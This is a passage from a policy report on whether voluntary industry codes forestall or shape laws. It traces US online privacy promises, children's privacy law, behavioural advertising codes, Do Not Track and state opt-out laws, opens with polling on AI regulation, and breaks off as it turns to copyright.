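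Opposition to self-regulation looks much stronger in American polling. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The difference from the conjoint experiment is probably due in part to the questions. A poll that asks only who should set the standards makes people focus on that, whereas respondents in the experiment could choose a proposal for its emphasis on safety even if it left firms in charge. The poll also covered only the United States.

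Neither survey shows whether AI companies can reduce demand for a law by making promises. People may prefer government regulation in principle and still want it less once firms have acted, as happened in the environmental experiments. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people's trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with whether they thought AI needed regulation. This is a reason to doubt that a pledge would weaken support for regulation just by making companies seem more trustworthy, although correlational evidence can't rule it out.

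If the environmental results carry over to AI, a pledge would need to cover nearly the whole industry to reduce demand for regulation by much. It's unclear whether people would see an agreement like the 2023 White House accord as meeting that standard, since it included most of the best-known American developers but no Chinese ones. Researchers could tell respondents which developers had and hadn't signed, then ask about a specific bill.

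## The early web: website privacy promises and content labels, 1995 to 2003

When shops and publishers moved onto the web in the mid-1990s, no general US law governed what they could do with the personal data they collected there. They adopted privacy policies, trade guidelines and certification seals. The FTC surveyed websites to see how many were taking part, and told Congress whether it thought that was enough. This left an unusually good record of how voluntary promises affected an agency's decision to ask for a law.

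The government invited those promises. In its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the White House argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate. It also warned that it would reconsider this approach if industry didn't protect privacy effectively, and said that children's data might require government action. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow the same principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

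### Industry writes its guidelines

In March 1998, the FTC asked trade groups to send in their guidelines for a report on online privacy that it had promised Congress by June. It received nine sets. *Privacy Online: A Report to Congress* (Landesberg, Levin et al., 1998) compared them with the Fair Information Practices, which it condensed into four duties plus a means of enforcement. A website should give notice of what it does with personal data, offer a choice about secondary uses, give people access to their data so they can correct it, and keep the data secure. All nine sets encouraged notice and most encouraged some choice. Most ignored access and security, and very few included any enforcement.

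Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, responded that companies could write new guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. Later that month the Online Privacy Alliance, a new coalition of companies and trade associations, announced its own guidelines. Members agreed to post a policy stating what data they collected, how they used it and whether they passed it on. They also agreed to let people opt out of unrelated uses.

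The guidelines gave members a lot of discretion. They called for "reasonable and appropriate" access, which the Online Privacy Alliance's *Privacy Guidelines Commentary* (1998) interprets as a way for customers to check information they had supplied, not as a right to see everything in a company's files. The Alliance didn't monitor its members or punish them for breaking the guidelines.

Much of the content came from governments. The commentary cites the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a major influence. It also describes the access provisions as an attempt to follow a Commerce Department paper on self-regulation. In a draft of that paper, NTIA, the department's telecoms agency, had told industry roughly what to write, calling for substantive rules and ways to make companies comply.

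The Alliance relied on privacy seals for enforcement, which websites could display if they followed a certifier's rules. TRUSTe launched the first seal in June 1997 and later based its standards on the Alliance's guidelines. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) reports that TRUSTe planted traceable entries in companies' databases to check whether they honoured requests for removal. By July 1999 TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees. BBBOnLine, a rival programme that the Better Business Bureaus had launched that March, had 42 sites. It charged between $150 and $3,000 a year, which probably deterred few large companies, but changing how a business handled data could cost far more.

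### What the surveys found

The FTC's first survey, in March 1998, covered 1,402 commercial sites, including a random sample of 674 and a group of 111 popular ones. Staff defined disclosure of a data practice broadly, counting even an invitation to join a mailing list or a children's site's statement that it could do whatever it wanted with the data. Even so, only 14% of the random sample disclosed anything.

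Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two industry-funded surveys in March 1999, and the FTC ran its own survey in early 2000.

| Sample | Sites | Collected personal data | Disclosed at least one practice | Posted a full privacy policy | Addressed all four duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1998 | 674 | 92% | 14% | 2% | 1 site |
| Random, 1999 | 361 | 93% | 66% | 44% | 10% |
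| Random, 2000 | 335 | 97% | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| Most popular, 1998 | 111 | 97% | 71% | 44% | 5 sites |
| Most popular, 1999 | 100 | 99% | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| Most popular, 2000 | 91 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 42% |

The 1998 figures for full policies and the 2000 figures for all four duties are shares of the sites that collected personal data. The jump from 14% to 66% in the random samples exaggerates the improvement, because the FTC drew its 1998 sample from nearly all US commercial sites, while the later surveys drew only from busy ones. The popular groups are easier to compare. Companies had been much quicker to describe what they did with data than to give people control over it. By 2000, nearly all of the popular sites had a privacy policy, but fewer than half addressed all four duties.

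### The FTC asks for a law

In July 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (1998) told Congress that some recent initiatives were promising but that effective self-regulation still faced considerable barriers. It outlined a law that Congress could consider if industry failed. A year later, the commissioners voted 3–1 to issue a report concluding that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". There, Landesberg and Mazzarella cite the Alliance's guidelines, the seals and Culnan's results as evidence of progress, but note that few sites had adopted all four duties. The agency gave voluntary action as a reason for waiting, which is direct evidence that such action delayed a request for a law.

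In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–2 to change its position and, in *Privacy Online* (2000), asked Congress to require consumer websites to fulfil all four duties and to have an agency write the detailed rules. The majority praised industry leaders but doubted that the rest of the market would follow them. Only 8% of sites in the random sample displayed a privacy seal, compared with 45% of the most popular sites. The majority's reaction fits Malhotra and colleagues' finding that narrow programmes do little to reduce demand for a law.

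*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* objected that no self-regulatory programme gets every company to join, so self-regulation would always fail the majority's test. Swindle also called the majority's comparison with 1999 "bogus", because the new survey used a stricter standard for counting a site as addressing a duty. On the closest comparable basis, the share of sites addressing all four duties had risen from 10% to 25% in the random sample and from 22% to 57% in the popular group. Swindle was right that the headline figures understated the improvement, but even by his figures, three-quarters of the random sample fell short of the standard.

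Swindle's criticism of the economic case was stronger. The majority had cited a projection that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. He pointed out that the projection assumed industry would do nothing and government would legislate, which would confirm people's fears, so it was a poor argument for legislation. He also complained that the majority had not weighed the costs of its proposal.

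Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, wanted a law that required only clear notice. He argued in a statement to the Senate, published by the Federal Trade Commission (2000), that well-informed customers could then choose companies whose policies they liked. He accepted that privacy was unlike most purchases, since people can't retrieve personal data once it has spread. He also wanted the law to cover offline businesses, because a local bookshop could compile the same records of people's reading as an online one.

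### Why no general statute followed

Congress didn't pass a general online privacy law. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such a law and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. The Senate Commerce Committee approved Senator Ernest Hollings's Online Personal Privacy Act in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. By then the September 2001 attacks had shifted attention towards security, and the dotcom crash had probably made legislators warier of imposing costs on internet companies.

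This is partly a case of industry forestalling a law. There is good evidence that industry's efforts delayed the FTC's request for a law by at least a year, but much weaker evidence that they held one off after May 2000, when the agency had already concluded that they weren't enough. Opponents of a law could still cite industry's progress. Swindle's dissent lists campaigns by more than a dozen trade bodies, including a DMA programme that more than 2,000 companies had joined. But the change of leadership at the FTC might have ended the push for a law anyway.

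The Online Privacy Alliance's membership eventually fell from 80 organisations to about 30, according to its Wikipedia entry. If that is right, it fits the forestalling model, in which firms regulate themselves less when a law is less likely. The privacy researchers Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon later described a similar decline in other privacy programmes.

### Children's privacy

Congress acted much faster on children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act became law in October 1998, four months after the FTC recommended legislation. The advertising industry already had its own rules, which the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), a self-regulatory body within the Better Business Bureaus, had issued in April 1997.

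| | CARU guidelines, April 1997 | FTC proposal for children 12 and under, June 1998 | Act, October 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that would let someone contact a child offline | Parent's prior consent | Parent's prior consent | Parent's prior, verifiable consent, with limited exceptions |
| Data that a site posts publicly or shares | Parent's prior consent | Parent's prior consent | As above |
| Email address for the site's own use | Notice to parent, who can opt out | Notice to parent, who can opt out | As above |
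| Who must comply | Advertisers, voluntarily | Commercial children's sites | Children's sites, and others that knowingly collect data from under-13s |

The FTC's proposal closely followed the structure of CARU's guidelines. Landesberg and colleagues use the same phrase about consent, "regardless of the intended use", for both, but this isn't evidence of copying because they were summarising CARU's text in their own words. The FTC had also held a workshop on children's data in June 1996, before CARU issued its guidelines, so both may have come from the same discussions.

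The Online Privacy Alliance's principles are a closer match. In them, the Alliance told sites not to use a "special game, prize, or other activity" to get more data from a child than the activity needed. The act has a similar limit for a "game, prize offer, or other activity", which the FTC had not included in its June recommendations. The wording is distinctive enough to suggest that one text influenced the other, but it's unclear which came first, since the Alliance's commentary dates from a month after the act.

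Congress certainly knew about the industry's rules. In its testimony for the bill, *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), the Federal Trade Commission credited CARU, the DMA and the Alliance with helping to build a consensus on how much protection children should have. It also said that most sites ignored the guidelines. Of the 212 children's sites it surveyed, 89% collected personal data from children, but only 23% told them to ask a parent first and 1% required a parent's consent. CARU had achieved very high compliance in older media but not online, where many site owners had no connection with it. The guidelines apparently served as a draft for the law even though they failed to change most companies' behaviour, so this is a fairly strong case of codification.

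The act also gave industry codes a continuing role. Under the US Code's *Safe harbors* (2019), a website can satisfy the FTC's rules by following FTC-approved guidelines from industry representatives or others. An approved programme's own disciplinary procedures can take the place of a formal FTC investigation. In 2001 CARU's programme became the first to win FTC approval, which gave the body that wrote the early guidelines an official role in enforcing the law.

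Children were an easier case for legislators partly because the main argument for leaving privacy to the market didn't apply. Leary's proposal depended on informed customers choosing between companies, and few people think a ten-year-old can do that. In one survey, 97% of parents whose children used the internet opposed the sale of children's data. Fear of sexual predators also made legislation easier, although the FTC told the Senate that little evidence directly linked predators to commercial data collection.

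The law may have favoured larger companies. Swindle cited press reports that some small sites had stopped serving children, and one lawyer's estimate that compliance would cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. But these reports appeared within weeks of the rules taking effect, and the lawyer represented companies that had to comply.

### Broken promises and compulsory policies

For adults, the FTC relied on its existing power to stop deceptive business practices. In its first internet privacy case, the agency accused GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, of misrepresenting why it collected members' data. In a settlement that became final in February 1999, GeoCities agreed to post a clear privacy notice and to get parents' consent before collecting data from children. The next case was against Liberty Financial, which ran a site for young investors and stored children's answers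 in identifiable form after promising to keep them anonymous.

The Alliance accepted this kind of enforcement, warning in its commentary that a business with a privacy policy "is legally exposed if it does not honor the policy". But a company that made no privacy promises didn't face this risk, and Landesberg and colleagues acknowledge that the FTC generally couldn't force companies to adopt a policy. Privacy advocates had anticipated the problem in 1996, arguing that self-regulation works only if people also have enforceable rights, according to *General Practices and Concerns*, a chapter of an FTC staff report.

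California closed part of this gap with its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which took effect in July 2004. The act requires any commercial website that collects personal data from Californians to conspicuously post a privacy policy listing the kinds of data it collects and the kinds of third parties it shares them with. An operator that hasn't posted a policy has 30 days to do so after receiving notice. Since few national companies could exclude Californians, the law effectively applied across the country. It also gave the FTC more policies to enforce, because a false statement in a required policy can be as deceptive as one in a voluntary policy.

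The law codified posted privacy policies, but only the part that most companies had already accepted. It doesn't require a site to offer choice, and a site has to describe how people can review their data only if it already lets them do so. The law is closer to Leary's notice-only proposal than to the FTC majority's. Industry wasn't solely responsible for posted policies, since government reports had called for notice since 1973 and the FTC had spent years pressing companies to post them. But industry made them normal, which probably made them easier and less controversial to require.

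### Labels that software could read

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, worked on two kinds of label that were supposed to reduce the need for regulation. One was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a machine-readable format for privacy policies. A user would set preferences once, and the browser would compare them with each site's policy and flag or block whatever didn't match. In 1998 Landesberg and colleagues thought consumers might have P3P by early 1999. Swindle cited P3P in 2000 as a reason not to legislate, but the W3C didn't finish the standard until 2002. That year Congress told federal agencies to make their own websites' policies machine-readable, but it didn't require companies to do the same.

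The other was the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a format for labels that rated web pages for things like sex and violence. Publishers or outside organisations could label pages, and parents could set software to block pages with certain ratings. The White House supported competing rating systems and filters in its 1997 framework, arguing that they could make broadcast-style content rules unnecessary. The W3C (1997) published a note on how well its work on content and privacy fitted that framework.

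No federal law made the labels compulsory. PICS did not prevent content regulation, because the Communications Decency Act of 1996 had already banned indecent material online where children could see it. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in June 1997 on free speech grounds. In 2000 Congress required schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to install filters. Many filters worked from lists of blocked addresses, so the requirement gave publishers little reason to label their pages.

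## Online advertising codes and the opt-out laws that followed

A website that sells advertising space often lets an advertising network choose the ads. The network is a company that delivers ads on many unrelated sites. It puts a cookie, a small text file with an identifying number, in each visitor's browser. When that browser later loads a page on another site in the network, it sends the cookie back to the network, which adds the visit to its record.

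The FTC's *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) gives the example of someone who looks up flights to New York on a travel site, buys nothing, and later reads about baseball on a newspaper's site. An advertising network recognises the person's cookie and shows an advertisement for flights to New York. The network doesn't need the person's name to do this, but it may be able to attach a name and address to the browsing record if the person has registered with a participating site.

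The privacy promises websites made in the 1990s were poorly suited to advertising networks, because people rarely knew a network was involved and so had no reason to look for its privacy policy.

### What the networks promised in 2000

In the spring of 1999, the FTC invited the advertising networks to discuss self-regulation, and that November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). DoubleClick, one of the largest networks, had just bought a company that held the catalogue purchases of millions of named households, which raised the prospect of a network linking names to browsing histories. *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a note from the time by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the networks as "seeking to avoid new federal privacy regulations".

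Online advertising companies negotiated the text with staff from the FTC and the Commerce Department. Privacy groups had little part in the negotiations, according to *The National Advertising Initiative*, a critical history by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. In June 2000, seven senators asked the FTC to include privacy groups. Some of the groups saw a mock-up on 19 July, and the FTC published the final version eight days later.

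The NAI's *Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Preference Marketing* (2000) set different rules for data that could identify or locate a person, such as a name or email address, and for all other data, such as a browsing history tied only to a cookie. For the second kind, advertising networks had to give notice and let people opt out. The notice could appear in the privacy policy of the site a person was visiting, and networks had to require it in their contracts with sites.

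The rules were stricter for linking names to browsing data. A network could link a name to someone's future browsing if it showed them a prominent notice before they submitted their details and let them opt out. To link a name to browsing it had already recorded, it needed the person to opt in. The FTC explained that people had done that earlier browsing with different expectations. Networks also agreed not to build profiles from identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters, sexual behaviour or sexual orientation, or from Social Security numbers. The ban didn't cover profiles without names, such as a profile of someone who read about cancer.

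The opt-out had two weaknesses. It stopped a network from using browsing data to choose advertisements but not from collecting data to deliver and count them. The network also recorded the choice in a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies or changed browsers had to opt out again.

Members promised to join an outside enforcement programme with random audits and a complaints procedure. If none existed within six months, they would instead publish summaries of independent audits. The worst penalty a member faced was to lose a seal publicly and be reported to the FTC.

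### Praise for the code and a request for a law

All five commissioners applauded the principles, according to the FTC (2000). The majority called them "a solid self-regulatory scheme" in the FTC's *Online Profiling* but still asked Congress for "backstop legislation". NAI members had over 90% of the market by revenue and advertisements served, but only a law could bind the rest of the market, new entrants, and members who later quit. Networks also had no contract with some of the sites where their advertisements appeared, so they couldn't make those sites post a notice.

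The proposed law would have let an agency grant safe harbours to industry codes, and the FTC thought there was a good case that the NAI's code would qualify. If Congress had passed the law, the networks could have complied with it by following a code they had published themselves a few years earlier.

Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduce demand for strict rules mainly when the whole industry joins. The NAI came close to including the whole industry, yet the FTC wasn't satisfied, perhaps because regulators consider who will still be a member in five years. The code may even have persuaded one commissioner to vote for legislation. The FTC had split 3–2 in May over its request for a general online privacy law, but it approved the July report 4–1. Thomas Leary, who had dissented in part in May, still wanted a law limited to notice, but he voted for the July report partly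 because it properly recognised a comprehensive self-regulatory scheme.

Orson Swindle, the only commissioner to vote against the report, objected to regulating a whole industry because of the 10% of it that his colleagues could neither define nor identify. He also feared that asking for a law would give companies a reason to stop looking for voluntary solutions.

### Membership after the threat of a law faded

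Congress didn't pass the law, and the NAI shrank. The World Privacy Forum used archived web pages to count 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in both 2002 and 2003. In 2002 the NAI created a class of associate members who didn't have to follow the principles, and by 2005 they outnumbered full members.

Enforcement also weakened. The World Privacy Forum documents that TRUSTe, the privacy seal company that handled complaints about NAI members, published fewer details about them over time. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints, all about opt-out cookies. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, and from September 2006 it reported nothing. The World Privacy Forum found no public evidence that TRUSTe had conducted the audits the principles required. TRUSTe was an associate member of the NAI in 2005.

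Critics blame the decline in NAI membership on the end of political pressure, but the dotcom crash could also explain it. The FTC reported in 2009 that many networks had gone out of business by the early 2000s. If the crash had been the only cause, however, membership should have recovered with the market. US spending on online advertising rose from an estimated $6 billion in 2002 to over $16.6 billion in 2006, yet in 2007 an industry expert, Alan Chapell, counted only about ten full NAI members among at least 50 companies that offered behavioural targeting.

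Membership in the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) recovered once regulators returned to the subject. The FTC held hearings in late 2006 and a two-day public meeting on behavioural advertising in November 2007. The NAI had 34 members at the start of 2010 and 74 by mid-2011, and its *NAI Code of Conduct* (2013) mentions more than 90. This pattern fits the forestalling model.

### Regulators write a draft, and industry answers with an icon

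In December 2007 FTC staff took the unusual step of drafting principles for the industry to adopt. The final version, in February 2009, asked companies to do four things:

- explain behavioural advertising clearly and give people an easy way to refuse it;
- secure the data and keep it only as long as necessary;
- get consent before applying a changed policy to data they already held;
- get consent before using sensitive data.

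FTC staff rejected the distinction at the centre of the NAI's code. They argued that privacy protection should cover any data that someone could reasonably associate with a particular person, computer or device. But they excluded advertising based on visits to a single company's own site, or on the page a person was viewing or their current search. According to the FTC, Jon Leibowitz, a commissioner who soon became chairman, warned that this "could be the last clear chance" for self-regulation.

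The NAI had already revised its code in December 2008. The draft it published that April would have banned using some sensitive data, including data about children, but the final version allowed this with consent. In July 2009 a wider group of trade bodies, which became the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), published seven principles that covered many of the same topics as the FTC's four. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues note in *AdChoices?* (2011) that one of these bodies, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "fend off adverse legislation and regulation" among its core objectives.

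The DAA's main innovation was a small blue icon, usually labelled "AdChoices", that linked an advertisement to an explanation and an opt-out. Two studies in 2011 measured how often it appeared:

| | Mayer and colleagues | Komanduri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Home pages of the 500 most popular US sites | Four pages on each of the top 100 US sites |
| What they counted | Advertisements from outside networks | Pages with probable behavioural advertising and an NAI member present |
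| What counted as notice | An icon in or around the advertisement | An icon or link anywhere on the page |
| Result | 9.9% in August | 35% in spring, 50% in summer |

*Tracking the Trackers* (Mayer, Hernandez and Jagadeesh, 2011) included advertisements that didn't need an icon in its denominator, so its figure understates compliance. The page counts are more generous, since a page needed only one marked advertisement or a link in the footer to count. Neither team could tell which advertisements were behavioural. But industry representatives were saying about 80% of online advertising involved some kind of targeting. If that was right, many companies were ignoring the code two years after its publication.

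Parks Associates' *Consumers Don't Know What AdChoices Privacy Icon Is* reports that awareness of the AdChoices icon was 5% in 2011 and 6% in 2013, although by then companies were displaying it more than a trillion times a month. Like the NAI's opt-out, the one behind the icon covered targeted advertisements but not tracking.

### Do Not Track

In 2007, privacy groups proposed something simpler, a Do Not Track list modelled on the federal do-not-call registry. The idea soon became a browser setting. Users would turn it on once, and their browser would send every site a signal asking not to be tracked. Firefox and Internet Explorer added the signal in 2011. The W3C, the web's standards body, set up a group of companies, researchers and advocates to decide how sites should respond to it.

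On 23 February 2012, the day the White House asked Congress for a consumer privacy law, the DAA promised to start work immediately on recognising choices people made in their browsers. Its announcement, ANA's *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA'S Self-Regulatory Program* (2012), says officials had praised its programme at a White House event. The FTC's privacy report the following month cited industry's progress and didn't ask for a Do Not Track law. This is among the better evidence that the voluntary programme reduced pressure on lawmakers to act, although a divided Congress might not have passed such a law anyway.

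The agreement soon broke down. Microsoft announced that its next browser would have the signal on by default, and the DAA replied that its members needn't obey a choice that users hadn't made. In July 2013 the W3C group rejected the DAA's main proposal. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how long companies could store the addresses of pages a person had visited, but let them keep using conclusions such as "interested in travel".

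The DAA withdrew from the group that September. In a letter to the W3C, its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that the group hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant after two years, and accused the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, of abandoning proper procedure. Swire replied that the DAA had picked his actions as "the most convenient excuse" for leaving (Hobaugh, 2013). Some of the DAA's complaints were fair. Even Jonathan Mayer, one of the industry's sharpest critics, had already resigned because he saw no path to agreement.

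The companies were free to reject any outcome, and they would have lost money if many people had used the signal. The W3C group closed in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) put it, "adoption has not proceeded". By then, browsers had been sending the signal for eight years, and most sites had ignored it.

### How the codes compare with the state laws

California passed the first general state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the November ballot, and legislators passed the act within about a week so that he would withdraw his measure. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act followed in March 2021. The table compares both acts, as originally passed, with the 2000 principles.

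| | NAI principles, 2000 | California, 2018 | Virginia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising based on browsing tied to a cookie | Opt-out | Opt-out, if the data is sold | Opt-out |
| Linking a name to past browsing | Opt-in | Notice of new purposes | Opt-in if incompatible with the purposes disclosed |
| Sensitive data | Banned if identifiable | Opt-out of sale, as for other data | Opt-in |
| Children | No separate rule | Opt-in to sale for under-16s | Parental consent for under-13s |
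| Access to data | "Reasonable access" to identifiable data | Right to see and delete | Right to see, correct, delete and copy |
| Enforcement | Seal programme or audits | Attorney general; individuals can sue over data breaches | Attorney general only |
| Chance to correct a violation first | Yes | 30 days | 30 days |

For ordinary behavioural advertising, all three let a company proceed until a person objects. The laws aren't always stricter than the code. The NAI's principles required a network to get opt-in consent before adding names to old browsing records, whereas the California statute required only notice. The biggest changes are that the laws bind companies that never joined a trade body and that a public official enforces them.

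The laws also cover more data. California counts cookie identifiers and browsing history as personal information, which is close to what the FTC's staff had recommended in 2009. Virginia keeps part of the older distinction. A company that stores browsing records separately from the information that would identify someone doesn't have to let that person see, correct or delete the records.

At first it was unclear whether California's opt-out covered most behavioural advertising, because companies argued that letting an ad network place a cookie wasn't a sale. Voters settled this in November 2020 by approving a second Mactaggart initiative, which extended the opt-out to data shared for cross-site advertising, let people limit the use of sensitive data, and created a privacy agency.

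Virginia's definition of targeted advertising seems to derive from the codes. In 2000 the NAI described its members' business as collecting data "over time and across Web pages" to predict people's characteristics or preferences. The DAA's 2009 version referred to using web viewing over time and across "non-affiliate" sites to predict "preferences or interests". Virginia's act covers advertisements selected based on a person's activities "over time and across nonaffiliated websites" to predict "preferences or interests". It excludes advertisements based on activity on a company's own sites, advertisements based on the current page or search, and the measurement of advertising performance. The DAA's code had equivalent exclusions.

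This wording is so distinctive that an independent origin is unlikely. But FTC staff had proposed excluding single-site and current-page advertising five months before the DAA published its code, so two of the exclusions may have come from the government. The definition also reached Virginia through the Washington Privacy Act, an earlier bill that Microsoft supported but that never passed. Microsoft was an NAI member by 2011, so it knew the advertising codes well.

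In 2000, Leary thought that people who refused profiling shouldn't have a legal right to the same benefits as people who allowed it, because they would be enjoying content supported by other people's data. Virginia's law addressed this issue by letting a company charge a different price, or offer a different quality of service, to someone who has opted out of targeted advertising. The Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) attacked this as discrimination against people who used their rights.

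### Who drafted the state bills

Virginia state senator Dave Marsden, the bill's chief sponsor, said that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft, according to The Markup's *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022). Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which draws on confidential company documents, also reports that Amazon wrote the bill, and that it had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over the preceding years. The evidence of authorship is unusually strong because it comes from both the bill's sponsor and internal company documents.

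Virginia's law then became a template. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021) examined bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and found that 14 had bills built on Virginia's framework or a weaker one. These bills typically allowed tracking unless people opted out, and didn't let them sue. EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) later counted 17 states with what it called industry-drafted laws. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, was campaigning for a stricter bill in Massachusetts at the time, and its label is too broad, because a state that copies Virginia's law and then amends it hasn't necessarily let companies draft its own. Connecticut, for example, started with a strong bill and weakened it after technology and healthcare coalitions objected, according to Issue One's *Data Privacy Report* (2023).

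Companies could have done this lobbying without publishing a code. Amazon, for example, doesn't appear on the list of NAI members that Komanduri and colleagues checked in 2011. The codes probably made the lobbying easier by giving the industry a tested definition and two decades of practice with opt-outs, but nobody has shown that Virginia's legislators relied on the codes.

Industry's influence also has limits once a law is in place. Virginia's legislature later voted unanimously to ban the sale of precise location data, according to Consumer Reports. Maryland's 2024 act bans the sale of sensitive data altogether.

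### Opt-out signals that companies must obey

The failure of Do Not Track directly affected California's rules. A 2013 state law had required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. When the attorney general's office wrote regulations for the 2018 act, it reviewed those disclosures and found that most businesses said they didn't respond. The office concluded that businesses would also ignore any new signal if obeying it were optional. In 2020, it required them to treat a browser signal as a valid request to opt out of sales.

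A coalition of researchers, publishers and browser makers released such a signal, the Global Privacy Control, that October. It works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding a short line to each request for a page. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims including that it had ignored the signal.

By January 2026 about a dozen states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Texas, required companies to honour such signals, though Virginia did not. California now requires businesses to show visitors that they have processed the signal, and from January 2027 another state law will require browsers to offer the setting. Mozilla and Microsoft had voluntarily built the earlier signal into their browsers, but when California passed the browser law, Google's Chrome, the most popular browser, didn't support the Global Privacy Control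 without an extension.

California also replaced the industry's icon. The DAA had designed a new icon for people who wanted to use their rights under the 2018 act, but the state commissioned tests of its own candidates, including the trial with 1,002 residents in *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing*. It eventually adopted a blue switch that university researchers had designed.

The industry's programmes still exist. According to the Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the NAI requires its members to undergo annual privacy reviews and lobbies on state and federal bills. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey 2026* (2026), conducted for the DAA in February 2026, 78% of American adults said that an icon giving them information and choices about advertisements would be useful, but this does not show how many use the existing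 icon.

### Europe starts from consent

In the European Union, the law came first. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and older rules on cookies generally require advertisers to get consent before tracking people across sites. In April 2018, the advertising industry's trade body, IAB Europe, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a set of rules and technical specifications for requesting that consent.

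A site that uses the TCF shows a banner, and software turns the visitor's answers into a coded string of characters. The site passes this string to the companies that bid to show the visitor an advertisement, so each can check whether it has permission. IAB Europe writes the rules and can suspend companies that break them.

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and found that the TCF broke the GDPR. IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard and didn't handle anyone's data. A Brussels court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 March 2024 in case C-604/22. It held that the TCF's consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address, even if IAB Europe can't make that link without help. It also held that a trade body that sets binding rules for storing and sharing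 such data can be a joint controller, which shares legal responsibility for how its members store and share it. But the court found that IAB Europe wasn't automatically responsible for what companies did with the data afterwards.

In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine and IAB Europe's responsibility for the string. The TCF remained in use, though IAB Europe had tightened it in 2023 by barring companies from citing their own "legitimate interest" to personalise advertisements without consent.

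The TCF came after the consent requirement and so couldn't have shaped it, but it did influence how companies implemented it. European authorities tested the TCF against existing law instead of treating it as a draft for new law. Under their approach, a trade body that seriously enforces its code may become liable for its members' conduct, a risk American trade bodies haven't faced.

### The default survived and the tools didn't

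On the choice of default, this case counts as codification. American states that adopted an opt-out for behavioural advertising chose the arrangement that networks had proposed in 2000, and many of them used a definition that seems to come from the industry's codes. The contrast with Europe shows that lawmakers could have chosen a different default.

The opt-out predates the NAI, however. Direct marketers had used one since the 1970s, and in 2000 the FTC's majority accepted it for browsing data that wasn't linked to names. Mactaggart, who had no stake in the advertising business, also chose an opt-out for California. Legislators might therefore have chosen the same default without the codes, though probably not the same definition.

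The tools fared much worse. Opt-out cookies disappeared when people cleared their browsers, few people recognised the icon, and the audits lapsed when regulators lost interest. California's attorney general clearly rejected a voluntary approach, treating companies' refusal to honour Do Not Track as a reason to make its successor compulsory.

The new signals may also make the industry's default less valuable. Under the 2000 principles, people had to find a web page and repeat their choice whenever they lost the cookie that stored it. Now they can refuse every site at once with one browser setting, so how much data networks lose depends heavily on how prominently browser makers display the setting.

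## File sharing: agreements between the music, film and technology industries

Advertising networks wrote their own code after talks with regulators, but in copyright law, industries with opposing interests have traditionally bargained over the wording of a bill and Congress has enacted what they agreed. Litman found in *Copyright Compromise and Legislative History* (1987) that most of the language of the US Copyright Act of 1976 came from authors, publishers and other interested parties, not from members of Congress or their staff. The process took 21 years, according to Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues in *A Brief History of Copyright Revision* (2026). The parties settled some terms early. Tushnet's notes on the *29th Annual BTLJ BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026) record that publishers, songwriters and authors agreed in April 1965 on what counted as a work made for hire and on how authors could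 take back rights they had transferred.

Litman (1989) argues in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* that this method produces laws that suit their participants and work poorly once new technology arrives. The makers of piano rolls and phonographs were not among the negotiators when the Librarian of Congress convened conferences on a new copyright law in 1905. They fought the resulting bill, and the 1909 act let them record any song that a composer had already let someone else record, for two cents a copy.

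Negotiating a bill in this way is lobbying. It counts as codification only if the parties had first adopted their own text, as record companies and electronics makers did for digital tape.

### Digital tape and the Athens agreement

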